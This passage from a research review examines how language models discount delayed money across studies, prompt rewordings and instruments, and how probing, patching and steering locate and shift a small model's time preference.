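The second row includes the seven models, but they cannot have raised its median. Their amounts for the one-year wait were all $110 or less, so the median for the countries alone is $200 or higher.

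The discount rate in the mixed row, which consists mostly of countries, falls as the delay grows, as it did in Thaler's data. The rate in the models' row roughly doubles, the reverse of the hyperbolic pattern.

The models seem to have calculated their answers from round interest rates, despite the prompt's statement that no calculation was needed. At 10% a year, compounded annually, $100 grows to $259 in ten years. At 12% it grows to about $310, which was the highest ten-year answer from any model. The lowest was $150, which is what simple interest at 5% gives. A model that used a savings account rate for the one-year question and a stock market return for the ten-year question would produce a rising rate like this one, though nobody has checked whether the models do this.

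Erdem and Ashok also fitted the β-δ model, but their own table contradicts their report that four of the seven language models have a δ above 1. A δ above 1 would mean that money becomes more valuable to a model the longer the wait for it. In their formula, δ is the ninth root of the one-year answer divided by the ten-year answer, so it exceeds 1 only if a model's answer is a smaller amount for a ten-year wait than for a one-year wait. Every model's median was at most $110 for one year and at least $150 for ten, so every δ calculated from those medians is below 0.97.

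Erdem and Ashok also report a β of 1.13 for Gemini, and this one does fit the table, where Gemini's answers are $100 for a one-year wait and $310 for a ten-year wait. They take a β above 1 as a sign of poor reasoning. It may be, but requiring nothing extra for a one-year wait and about 12% a year for a ten-year wait is odd rather than incoherent.

### Sixteen models choosing for a user

Fish and colleagues tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. The table shows the annual interest rates implied by seven models' choices. It also shows the fraction of a reward's value that remains after a one-year delay, calculated as exp(−r), where r is the one-year rate.

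| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | Value kept after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 95% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.4% | 4.8% | 7.3% | 5.6% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 95% |
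| Grok 3 Beta | 8.4% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.6% | 94% |
| Median of all 16 | 6.7% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.7% | 95% |

GPT-4.1 had the lowest one-year discount rate, at 3.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest. Across all the models, a reward delayed by a year keeps between 89% and 97% of its value, far more than in any of the human estimates so far, which run from 10% to 53%.

The high one-month rates correspond to small amounts of money. At its one-month rate of 24.8% a year, Gemini 3 Pro Preview would require an extra $2.09 to wait a month for $100, compared with $1.01 at its one-year rate. Adding about a dollar for the inconvenience of a delayed payment would explain the difference, and Fish and colleagues suggest a similar explanation when they mention switching costs. For GPT-4o, the gap between the two rates is worth less than 60 cents.

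After the first month, the rates barely fall. Twelve of the 16 models have a higher rate over five years than over one. Many of these increases are tiny, and one of 0.2 percentage points is not meaningful because the one-year offers went up in one-dollar steps. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 rises from 5.7% to 9.0%, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 5.8% to 8.5%. Under a hyperbolic curve, the rate would fall for every model. The results look more like a roughly constant interest rate plus a small fee for any wait.

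The models' answers were orderly. All the models that took the competence test scored at least 0.94 out of 1. Gemini 1.5 Pro did not take it because Google had already retired the model. Reliability, which measures consistency, was at least 0.80 for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, and was higher for models released later.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether a trivial change to the prompt, telling the model the user's name, would alter the rates. They tried 36 names on six of the models. The paper gives the delay in this test as one month in one place and one year in another. It must have been one year, because the paper lists Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate without a name as 12.0%, which is its one-year rate. Differences between models explained 97.9% of the variation in the rates, and the names had no significant effect overall. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did apply a slightly higher rate for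 names associated with women (13.0%) than for men's names (12.3%).

A name is a very mild test, though. It changes neither the sums nor the form of the question.

### The same two models, asked in two ways

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* used the 27-question Monetary Choice Questionnaire, whereas *Utility Engineering* and the studies above used questions designed or adapted for models. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025 a day, and Qwen3-8B, a Gemini model and a Claude model each had a k of 0.0016. The human controls in Kirby and colleagues' study had a k of 0.013, so the models' discount rates were five to eight times lower.

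Three different models have exactly the same k because the questionnaire can produce only a few values. One group of questions has a break-even k of about 0.0010 a day and the next group about 0.0025, so any chooser that switches between the two groups scores 0.0016.

A bigger problem with reading these scores as discount rates is that the questionnaire can't distinguish a chooser who weighs the delay from one who ignores its length, because it pairs large premiums with short waits and small premiums with long ones. Suppose someone wants 15% extra for any wait, whether a week or a decade. She takes $67 now over $75 in 119 days, because waiting adds only 12%. She takes $85 in 91 days over $69 now, because waiting adds 23%. If she answers every question this way, she scores 0.0016 with perfect consistency. The hyperbolic curve then implies that a year's delay lowers a reward's value to her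 by 37%, when the true figure is 13%.

In the paper's second method, the researchers replaced the fixed amounts in each of the 27 questions with a search for the later sum at which the model's choice flipped, going up to 20 times the immediate sum. Qwen3-4B's choice flipped on 26 questions, with a median k of 0.018 a day. Qwen3-8B's flipped on only eight, with a median k of 0.057. Both medians are higher than the human controls' 0.013, although the same models had looked five and eight times more patient with the fixed amounts.

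The paper's summary, that models discount several times less steeply than people, therefore rests on the questionnaire alone. The search does not establish that models discount more steeply, because the human figure also comes from the questionnaire and people might score differently on the search. The models' results also varied widely between questions. Qwen3-4B's k reached 0.66 a day on one of them, so no single rate, including its median, describes its answers.

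#### Personas and written reasoning

The researchers repeated both methods after telling the models to answer as a person with a heroin addiction. On the questionnaire, this raised k by a factor of about 1.6 for both Qwen models. Kirby and colleagues found that k was 1.9 times as high in their patients as in their controls, so the increase in the models was nearly as large proportionally, although their k was much lower to begin with.

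The result changed when Qwen3-8B played the same persona but reasoned in writing before each choice. It took the later reward on 22 of the 27 questions, explaining that delaying gratification might help with recovery. In one case it chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately. It seems to have drawn on advice about how patients ought to behave rather than on how they choose in experiments.

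Without a persona, reasoning made the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, much less willing to wait. The researchers found a flip on only ten questions, down from 26. In one of the others, the model took $31 today over $620 in a week, explaining that immediate money is useful for immediate needs. A question like this has no k and is left out of the median, so the median of 0.037 a day for the remaining ten makes the model look more patient than it was. Reasoning had little effect on Qwen3-8B's median, which went from 0.057 to 0.046.

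Both are small models. The larger models in *EconEvals* also reasoned before choosing, but did nothing similar. Refusing to wait a week for twenty times the money is better described as a failure to do the task than as extreme impatience, and a competence test would have caught it.

### All the results on one scale

The next table converts each result into the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it is delayed by one year. For a hyperbolic curve, this fraction is 1/(1 + 365k), where k is the discount rate per day. For an open-ended answer, it is $100 divided by the sum the chooser wanted in one year instead of $100 now.

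| Chooser | Source | Value kept after one year |
|---|---|---|
| People with a heroin addiction | Kirby and colleagues | 10% |
| Their control group | Kirby and colleagues | 17% |
| People offered $15 now | Thaler | 25% |
| 645 people making delay choices | Enke and colleagues | 44–53% |
| Typical answer across 53 countries | Erdem and Ashok | 50% or less |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Goli and Singh | Less than people |
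| GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and one other | Ross and colleagues | Less than people |
| Seven models from 2024 and 2025 | Erdem and Ashok | 91–100%, median 95% |
| 16 models from 2024 and 2025 | Fish and colleagues | 89–97%, median 95% |
| A Claude and a Gemini model, questionnaire | *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* | 63% |
| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire and then search | *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* | 52%, then 13% |
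| Qwen3-8B, questionnaire and then search | *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* | 63%, then 5% |

The questionnaire's one-year figures depend on the hyperbolic curve, but the choice of curve makes little difference for the patient models. With a k of 0.0016, the hyperbolic curve gives 63% after a year, while an exponential curve that matches it at six months gives 60%.

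The choice of human row matters a lot more. Qwen3-4B's 52% is three times the figure for Kirby's controls, but about the same as the estimates from Enke and colleagues. The controls are the right comparison because they answered the same kind of questions, though unlike the model, they had a chance of receiving what they chose. The choice makes no difference for the 23 entries in the two large model studies, because they are all above every human row.

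### Why do the newer results differ?

One possible explanation is that newer models are more patient, and comparisons within each developer partly support it. The single discount rate that best fits Anthropic's models across all four delays fell from 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3% for Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's fell from 6.7% for GPT-4o to 4.9% for GPT-5. Google's fell from 7.4% to 5.4%, then rose to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, its newest model in the study.

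But these changes are tiny compared with the gap. The oldest models that Fish and colleagues tested already valued a reward a year away at more than 90% of its immediate value. OpenAI released GPT-4o about six months after GPT-4 Turbo, so if the models alone account for the shift, OpenAI's went from discounting more steeply than people to hardly discounting at all in that time. Giving both generations the same questions would settle whether they do, but nobody seems to have done this. Researchers could still run the test on at least the old open models, such as Llama 2, which are still available to download.

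The trend would also be unusual. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models with experiments designed to reveal human biases. They found that answers in tasks about preferences become more human-like as models become larger or more advanced. If discounting had followed that pattern, the newer models would have moved from below the human range into it, but the large model studies put them well above it.

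Differences between instruments explain part of the disagreement. The results for the two Qwen models show that the method can move a result from one side of the human benchmark to the other, and those for the Claude and Gemini models suggest the same. A chooser with an annual rate of 5% would accept all 27 of the questionnaire's later offers, because even the least generous pays 5.8% a year. A score of 0.0016 a day means turning down about nine of them and corresponds to an initial rate of 58% a year, many times the rate of any Claude or Gemini model in *EconEvals*. The questionnaire's sums are small, between $11 and $85, so an extra dollar or two may not be worth a wait of months. The models also had no room to calculate.

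In *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o's discount curve bent so visibly that its annual discount rate was probably 10% or more, unless the curve dropped sharply at the start. In *EconEvals*, GPT-4o's rate was about 6% at every delay beyond a month.

Choosing for a user can't be the main cause of the models' patience, although a careful assistant might reasonably apply a financial adviser's standards to someone else's money and be more impulsive with its own. Erdem and Ashok told their models that they were interested in the model's *own* preference, and the median answer for a one-year wait was $105. In *EconEvals*, where the models chose for a user, the median one-year rate is equivalent to $105.65. The agreement also rules out the possibility that the *EconEvals* offers, which stopped at $120 for one year, drew the models towards low numbers, because Erdem and Ashok suggested no numbers.

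### Interest rates as the standard

The best explanation for that agreement is that the models treat the question as one about finance and answer with a market interest rate. From 2023 to 2025, one-year US government debt paid roughly 3.5% to 5.5%, and 11 of the 16 one-year rates in *EconEvals* lie between 3% and 6%. This would also explain why the ten-year answers contain round compound-interest sums and why the rate does not fall after the first month, since a market rate does not drop towards zero over time.

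An economist would tell people to choose between earlier and later payments by comparing the return from waiting with the interest rate, and answers chosen this way reflect that rate rather than anyone's patience. Most people do not answer this way. If newer models do, calling them "more patient than people" is misleading, because the two groups are answering different questions.

The same account may explain the exceptions, since a model that plays a person instead of solving a finance problem should discount more like a person. One example is the DeepSeek model tested by Mazyaki and colleagues, whose responses stated that it was simulating a typical human. Its switching points imply that a reward keeps 12% to 22% of its value after a year, compared with 17% for Kirby's controls. The account fits the questionnaire scores of Claude and Gemini less well, because they imply steeper discounting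 than any market rate would produce. It could still hold if those models added a charge for the trouble of waiting for small sums.

A researcher could test this by mentioning in the prompt that local savings accounts pay 15% a year, without telling the model to use that rate. If the model's indifference point for a one-year wait moves from about $105 to about $115, it is using the market rate as its standard. *EconEvals* has shown that models can apply a stated rate when the prompt says the user wants it, so inability would not explain an unchanged answer. A second version could replace the money with something hard to save or borrow against, such as the meal vouchers that Enke and colleagues gave people. The models' patience should then shrink or become erratic.

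### The part played by post-training

Post-training is a plausible source of these patterns, since developers use it to make models give sensible advice. But the comparisons above can't isolate its effect, because two models released a year apart also differ in size and training text.

Over all 14 of Erdem and Ashok's questions, the models' answers most resembled those of people in Tanzania. Erdem and Ashok suggest that this could come from the East African workers whom AI companies have hired to rate and label text, but they acknowledge that they can't show a causal link. The idea has little bearing on discounting, because eight of the 14 questions were about risk, and these dominated the largest component of the differences between respondents. The models could therefore answer like Tanzanians about gambles but very differently from them about delays.

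A proper test of post-training's effect would compare models that differ only in their post-training. Some developers publish both the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the assistant made from it. A base model won't reliably follow an instruction to reply with one letter, but a researcher can write the choice as an unfinished document ("Offered $100 today or $120 in a year, I chose the") and compare the probabilities of the two endings. If the base model discounts like the people who wrote its training text and the assistant discounts at 5% a year, post-training caused the difference. Developers also tend to revise post-training with each release, so a result for one version may not hold for the next. The newest models Fish and colleagues tested date from November 2025, and there appear to be no published discount rates yet for the leading models of late 2026.

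## How stable are a model's time preferences across prompts and tasks?

Each discount rate in the previous section came from one set of prompts. If a slightly different prompt gives a different rate, the curve reflects the prompt as much as the model. A model's time preferences can be stable in several ways. Its answers may stay the same when a question is reworded. Its discount rate may be the same on different instruments, such as a price list and a series of separate choices. Or it may treat time the same way in different domains, such as money and hours in a waiting room.

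Some recent large models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, pass tests of whether their time preferences stay stable when prompts are reworded. There is less evidence that different ways of measuring these preferences give consistent results, and most of it comes from questions that models seem to answer by applying an interest rate. Almost no one has tested whether a model has the same discount rate in two domains.

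### Rewording the same question

Recent models' time preferences are fairly consistent within a single test. Fish and colleagues found this in *EconEvals*, and the Claude and Gemini models given the Monetary Choice Questionnaire made 25 of their 27 choices in line with a single discount rate, k. But a model that is consistent on one set of prompts can still answer differently when the wording changes.

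*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* tested how stable time preferences are by giving 30 models 960 versions of one investment decision. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and either $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. The researchers varied the order of the options, their labels, and the framing of the decision, for example as one for the head of a household or for a committee. Most versions also included a deadline for the payoff, between one month and 50 years away. The other 96 had no deadline, so the models only had to give a preference.

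Waiting for even the smallest long-term payment earns about 17% a year, because ln(100,000/20,000)/9.5 is 0.169. A model with a discount rate below 10% a year should therefore always choose the long-term option. The table shows how often five models chose it when there was no deadline, and how often they chose correctly when a deadline of one to five years ruled it out.

| Model | Chose long-term option, short-term listed first | Chose long-term option, long-term listed first | Correct with a deadline of 1 to 5 years |
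|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | 95–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% | 50% |

Without a deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly chose whichever option came second. Haiku's preference for the second position looks like a slight preference for waiting if we average the two orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, because Haiku then takes the long-term option 62% of the time.

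Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 preferred the long-term option whichever option came first. Their exceptions followed a pattern, with both models accepting every $300,000 and $500,000 offer and turning down only some of the $100,000 offers. Changing the framing shifted some of the 30 models by more than 20 percentage points but barely affected others.

Reasoning before answering seems to make choices less dependent on the order of the options. *Sparks of Rationality* asked questions such as whether to take $100 today or $105 tomorrow, then swapped the options and asked again. Models that wrote out their reasoning were more consistent than models that didn't.

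Paraphrasing the whole prompt is a larger change than reordering the options. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) wrote a prompt in which the model is an assistant to a user who has just arrived at an appointment. The user has already paid, has no other plans that day, and can get part of the money back by waiting. The model accepts or declines in one word. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave this prompt to five models, with a 60-minute wait, offers from $1 to $25, and a user in each of 193 countries. They recorded the amount at which each model switched from no to yes, then repeated the experiment with two paraphrases of the prompt.

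GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave similar prices under all three wordings. Mistral Large 3's average price for each continent was between $9 and $18 under the first two wordings, but under the third its price reached the $25 ceiling in all 193 countries. Claude Haiku 4.5 also reached the ceiling for most countries under the third wording. GPT-5.4 Mini gave nearly the same price everywhere under the original wording but gave different prices for different continents under both paraphrases.

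Random sampling is unlikely to explain such large changes, because He and colleagues ran every prompt five times at a temperature of 0. One possible cause is that the third wording mentions the 60-minute wait before the money and omits the word "reward", which both other versions use. The prompts differ in other small ways, so this is only a guess, but changing that one sentence would be an easy way to check.

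### When a deadline settles the answer

When the investment test sets a deadline of one, two or five years, only the six-month payment arrives in time. The question then has a correct answer, so it tests competence rather than patience.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* focuses mainly on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model. It picked the ten-year payment, which could not arrive before the deadline, in 47% to 53% of cases. It did so because it was choosing the first option, not because it was unsure. Swapping the two options changed its answer in every pair with a two-year deadline and in 94% of pairs with one-year and five-year deadlines. The original Qwen3-4B, run without reasoning, did worse and was correct only 24% of the time.

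Several larger models were correct 95% to 100% of the time, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5.4. (The paper credits GPT-5.4 with a perfect score, but its answer changed with the order in 4 of 144 pairs, so at least four answers were wrong.)

The stability of a model's preference without a deadline did not predict whether it would apply a deadline correctly. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had one of the firmest preferences when no deadline applied, yet it ignored deadlines when they were given. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had hardly any preference without a deadline but applied the deadlines perfectly. Testing only without deadlines would have made the Qwen model look more reliable.

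The paper argues that the Claude models follow a cutoff rule, choosing the short-term option for any deadline under ten years, rather than reasoning about whether a payment can arrive in time. Their choices fit that rule: they almost never chose the long-term option for deadlines below ten years, and chose it 99% of the time at ten. But the long-term payment always arrived in ten years, so a model that correctly compared the payment date with the deadline would switch at the same point. Moving the payment to seven years would distinguish the two explanations, because only a model that compared the dates would then switch at seven.

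The paper cites as further evidence for the cutoff rule that the smaller Claude models' answers depend on the order again at deadlines of 20 and 50 years. But both payments arrive in time at those deadlines, so the question is again about preference. Haiku and Sonnet had no firm preference without a deadline, and the same seems to be true here.

### Prompts that ask for patience

Some prompt changes should change a model's answers, such as an instruction to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Mazyaki and colleagues gave 12 models each of these instructions before the price list with 20 cents in four weeks. They defined a model's manipulability as the gap between its average discount factors under the two instructions. The largest possible gap on this list is 0.33.

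Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini, the two models that the paper classes as having a reasoning ability, came close to the expected pattern. Both became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told they were living through a disaster. GPT-4o discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented, which is the opposite of the expected effect.

A large gap between the discount rates measured with and without an instruction in the prompt means that the instruction can override the model's default rate. This isn't a sign of instability, because an assistant that can't become more patient when a user asks for long-term planning is less useful and no more dependable.

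A model can show low manipulability because its answers are stable or because they are erratic. Grok-3 and Gemma 3 gave the same answer on every trial, whatever the prompt. GPT-4o's and Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the same question varied so much that Mazyaki and colleagues compare such models to random number generators. None of the four models followed the instruction, so manipulability needs to be reported alongside the spread of repeated answers to distinguish the two cases.

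That spread matters because the list has only eight steps. In one transcript, Qwen3 switched at the fifth question on the first attempt and the fourth on the second. This one-question shift lowers the implied discount rate, k, by about a third.

The paper's abstract mentions a comparison with a sample of people, but the text reports neither the sample's size nor the people's answers, and it lists comparison with real human behaviour as future work. The experiment therefore shows how far prompts shift the models' choices, but not whether the same prompts would shift people's choices by a similar amount.

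### From one instrument to another

The disorderly choices in *Sparks of Rationality* came from two sets of questions. The main set used delays of 7 to 180 days, and the second, with delays of up to six weeks, sometimes moved the sooner payment into the future as well. The researchers fitted this surface to each model's choices:

P(later) = 1/(1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r)))

Here d is the extra delay and r is the premium for waiting, as a fraction of the sooner payment. An ordinary chooser has a negative b₁ and a positive b₂, so the premium that makes it indifferent between the two payments rises with the delay. For Qwen3-4B, this premium fell as the delay grew. Among the Qwen, Llama and Olmo models that *Sparks of Rationality* tested, only Qwen3-8B clearly showed the expected pattern. It did so both with and without reasoning, although the two modes gave different curves.

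These offers are better for testing people than for testing a patient model. Someone who discounts at 5% a year would wait in every one of these choices, except possibly when the offer is $54 today or $55 in 180 days. When a model's answers almost never change, a surface fitted to them has no meaningful slope. That can't explain Qwen3-4B's result, because its surface did include points of indifference and they moved in the wrong direction.

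The results for these two models depend on how they were tested. In the earlier search for indifference points, Qwen3-4B looked much more orderly than Qwen3-8B, but in *Sparks of Rationality* Qwen3-8B was the orderly one. Part of the difference may come from reasoning, since Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering in *Sparks of Rationality* but answered directly in the search.

Even a precise indifference point may mean very little. When Qwen3-4B played a person with a heroin addiction and reasoned before answering, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but switched to the delayed payment at $925. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* quotes the model's reasoning for both answers. The two passages are almost identical, and in both the model argues for taking the $47. The switch gives a k of 0.117 a day, the same as the median the paper reports for this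 condition. Only three questions in the condition produced a switch.

The choice of offers can also change the result. Before their main experiment, He and colleagues tried six combinations of the number and spacing of their offers between $1 and $25. Mistral Large 3's price for an hour's wait for a user in Afghanistan ranged from $12.30 to more than $25 when only the amounts in the prompt changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's price for a user in Switzerland stayed between $8.50 and $10.

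#### Framing and the size of the sums

*Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations*, a preprint, reports that models show three effects also seen in people: the magnitude effect, the sign effect (treating gains and losses differently) and the hidden-zero effect, in which choices depend on whether the options mention zero payoffs. With the zeros stated, the choice is between "$100 today and $0 in a month" and "$0 today and $120 in a month". The zeros add no information, so a model whose choice depends on them isn't stable under rewording.

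The preprint also reports that models discount exponentially, whereas *Utility Engineering* found that a hyperbola fitted GPT-4o much better. The magnitude effect could reconcile the two results, because in Mazeika and colleagues' test, as in Thaler's, the matching payment grew with the delay. Suppose a model discounts exponentially, at 30% a year for sums around $1,350 and at 20% a year for sums around $2,700. Its indifference points are $1,350 after one year and $2,718 after five. A hyperbola with a k of 0.35 a year gives nearly the same amounts, $1,350 and $2,750, so the model would look hyperbolic in their test even though it discounts each sum at a constant rate.

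The preprint argues that models don't simply repeat published findings, because they discount exponentially and lack the decimal effect, a change in people's patience when sums include odd cents. The exponential curve is the better evidence, since hyperbolic discounting is described very often in print. The decimal effect is obscure enough that a model could imitate the literature and still miss it. The preprint proposes that models represent large sums as closer in meaning to words about delay and the future, which makes waiting more likely. This association exists in the models' representations of words, but it doesn't by itself show what causes their choices.

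#### Where instruments agree

The best evidence that time preferences are stable across instruments is that Erdem and Ashok's open question and Fish and colleagues' separate choices both yield about 5% extra for a one-year wait. GPT-4o was tested in both studies and fits this pattern, but it does not seem to fit it in *Utility Engineering* or on the price list.

In the investment test without a deadline, GPT-5.4 took the $100,000 option 62.5% of the time, which puts its discount rate close to 17% a year. That is more than three times the rate Fish and colleagues estimated for GPT-5 over one and five years. The models differ, and a ten-year investment is riskier than a promised payment, so the higher rate may not reflect a different attitude to time. Still, a forecast based on the *EconEvals* rate would have been wrong about a third of these choices.

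### An hour of waiting in 193 countries

The appointment prompt doesn't measure a discount rate, because the payment is for giving up an hour, not for receiving money later. An impatient person on a low wage might accept an offer that a patient person on a high wage would refuse. The waiting-time studies therefore don't test whether a model's discount rate carries over from money to something else, although they show which factors influence the models' answers when a decision involves time.

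DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 priced an hour of waiting at about $6 to $7 for users in Europe and $1 to $2 for users in Africa, on average. A country's mean income explained more than 80% of the variation in these two models' prices. Survey scores for how patient a country's people are explained less than 30% for every model that He and colleagues tested. The two models seem to treat an hour of waiting roughly like an hour of lost earnings.

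All five models gave Europeans the highest prices on average. He and colleagues note that users might reasonably want advice that reflects local wages, but might also find it unfair that an assistant values their time less because of where they live. They do not say which view is right. According to their summary of earlier work, *Cash or Comfort?* found that models' decisions also varied with the prompt's language and the user's gender.

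These details matter much less when the question is about money. Fish and colleagues found that a user's name had almost no effect on the interest rates in *EconEvals*. Mazyaki and colleagues described the chooser as living in Iran, the United States or Europe, and none of their 12 models responded to the difference. Local wages are a better reason to change the price of an hour than to change the premium for waiting three weeks for 20 cents. Still, Ruggeri and colleagues found that people discount much more steeply where inflation is extreme, so a model that imitated people would respond to at least some changes of country.

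None of these studies measures the same model's discount rates for both money and another kind of reward. That comparison would require keeping the delays and the form of the question the same and changing only the reward, for example from dollars to days without pain. The indifference points would then show whether the model discounts both at the same rate or whether the 5% a year is specific to money.

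## Can a model's time preference be located inside it and changed?

Researchers can look inside a model for a time preference common to different rewards, instead of comparing its answers about each one. In a few open models, they have found internal activity that distinguishes short-term answers from long-term ones, and changing that activity shifts the models' choices. In one experiment, a pattern of activity from answers about planning also changed how much extra money a model required to wait.

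### Probing, patching and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each word or word fragment, it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer reads and adds to. Within each layer, a part called attention brings in information from earlier in the text, and then a part called the MLP processes each position separately.

Probing tests whether a layer of the model holds the difference between short-term and long-term answers. For example, a prompt might ask whether innovation should aim for products that can ship this quarter or for technologies that will matter in 20 years. A researcher feeds the model many answers of both kinds and trains a simple classifier, the probe, to tell them apart from one layer's activations. If the probe sorts new answers correctly, the distinction can be read from that layer, but the model may not use it.

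Activation patching tests whether a component of the model affects its choice between a short-term and a long-term answer. The researcher runs the model on one prompt that leads to the short-term answer and another that leads to the long-term answer. She then repeats the first run, replacing one component's output with its output from the second run. If the model now leans towards the long-term answer, that component affects the choice.

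Steering a model requires no second prompt. The researcher averages the activations for many long-term answers, subtracts the average for short-term answers, and adds the resulting vector to the activations while the model runs. Subtracting the vector instead should make short-term answers more likely.

### Where a small model makes the choice

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* looks for where the choice is made inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model that ignored deadlines in the investment test. It uses probing, patching and a faster approximation of patching, and concludes that they converge on layers 17 to 35. This is a loose result because that range covers more than half of the model's 36 layers, which are numbered from 0. Patching and its approximation both point more specifically to the attention in layer 24.

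The probe was most accurate in layer 26, where it correctly classified 119 of 120 test answers (99.2%). These answers contained no time words. One pair was "Firefighting and troubleshooting" and "Culture-building and capability development". The same probe correctly classified over 95% of answers that did mention dates or periods. But accuracy was already about 80% in the first layer, so word choice alone must separate many of the pairs. Because the researchers supplied the answers, the probe shows that the model distinguishes the two kinds of answer, but not which kind it prefers.

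The patching results are better evidence about choices. They come from 71 pairs of investment prompts. In one pair, the model picks $20,000 in six months when the prompt includes a sentence setting an eight-month horizon, and $500,000 in ten years when it doesn't. The researchers measured how much of the gap between two such prompts a patch removes:

Disruption = (y_original − y_patched)/(y_original − y_other)

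Here y is the difference between the model's scores for the two options, where 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it moved the model all the way to the other prompt's result. Patching the attention in layer 24 gave a disruption of about 0.56, more than patching any other attention or MLP component. Copying in the right activations repaired the choice less than copying in the wrong ones damaged it, which suggests the model holds the information in several places.

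In the eight-month example, only the sentence with the horizon and the place where the answer begins mattered. Attention seems to carry the horizon from that sentence to the start of the answer. Across thousands of prompts with horizons from seconds to centuries, the activations form clusters ordered by the length of the horizon. Over the four markers that separate the user's message from the assistant's reply, the activations then split into two groups, one for each choice. The groups overlap heavily at the first marker and are clearly separate by the last. The paper identifies this as the point where a graded horizon becomes a binary choice. This is plausible, but it rests on two-dimensional plots of a space with 2,560 dimensions, and the paper warns that such plots can distort.

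These results don't show that the model has components specifically for time. Attention in layer 24 was also the most important in another test, where the model classified goals such as cooking dinner or becoming a top chef as short-term or long-term. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks may share only a final step that turns a decision into an answer. A probe for an unrelated property, the reliability of a chain of reasoning, also reached about 95% accuracy across layers 19 to 31. Patching the same components while the model chooses the larger of two cities would show whether layer 24 handles time or decisions in general.

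### The best layer to read is not the best to steer

The researchers then built a steering vector from layer 26 and added it at nine layers, from 19 to 27. They measured its effect on 20 new questions by comparing the average log-probability per word fragment of the long-term and short-term answers. Without steering, the long-term answer led by 0.17. Steering worked best in layers 19 to 22. At layer 22, with a strength of 50, it raised the lead to 1.39.

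The paper describes this as 3.4 times higher relative odds for the long-term answer, because exp(1.39 − 0.17) is about 3.4. But this is an average per word fragment, so it doesn't measure how much more often the model would choose the long-term option. If both answers were six fragments long, for example, the odds of the whole answer would rise by a factor of exp(6 × 1.22), or about 1,500.

Steering also changed the model's advice on 13 open questions, such as how a team should handle a major challenge. It wrote about resilience and redesign when steered towards the long term, and about staying calm and taking immediate steps when steered towards the short term. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the answers from −10 for short-term to +10 for long-term, and the largest average shifts were +2.7 and −5.7. At a steering strength of 60, the output became incoherent.

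Steering was much weaker at layer 26, where the probe was most accurate. With a strength of 20, the long-term answer's lead was 0.40 there, compared with about 0.70 in layers 19 to 22. This is probably because a distinction is easiest to read once the model has finished computing it, when few layers remain that could act on a change. A vector added at layer 22 can still alter what the attention in layer 24 passes on, but layer 26 is too late for that. Activations also usually grow from layer to layer, so a vector of fixed length is a smaller relative change in a later layer.

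The researchers tested no layers before 19, and at a strength of 20, layer 19 did as well as any other, so the best layer for steering may be earlier. They suggest that steering works there because the choice is only starting to form, but their patching results are inconsistent about when it forms. For the eight-month example, they report in one place that patching recovers about half of the original preference at layer 19, and in another that it recovers only about a tenth at layer 20.

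### From planning questions to money

These tests didn't measure discounting, because they didn't offer sums of money to trade against delays. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, added a test that did. They used Qwen3-32B, a 64-layer model, with its written reasoning switched off. They built their steering vector from 400 questions with explicitly short-term and long-term answers, such as what a team can deliver in 30 days or what position it wants in 10 years. These questions didn't include the money questions they later used to test the vector.

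On 100 new planning questions, the model chose the long-term answer 77% of the time. Steering at layer 44 raised this share to 93% in one direction and lowered it to 34% in the other. Random vectors of the same length changed it by less than 6 percentage points.

In the money test, a user asks the model whether to take one sum now or another after a delay. Each steering condition had 768 prompts, covering every combination of 12 delays (an hour to ten years), eight immediate sums ($30 to $800) and eight later payments (1 to 100 times the immediate sum). For each delay, Mráz and Shenk estimated the multiple of the immediate sum at which the model was indifferent between the two payments. The table gives the geometric mean of these multiples over the 12 delays, with steering at layer 40.

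| Steering | Average indifference multiple | Share choosing the later payment |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term | 8.34 | 36% |
| None | 2.67 | 55% |
| Towards the long term | 1.12 | 80% |

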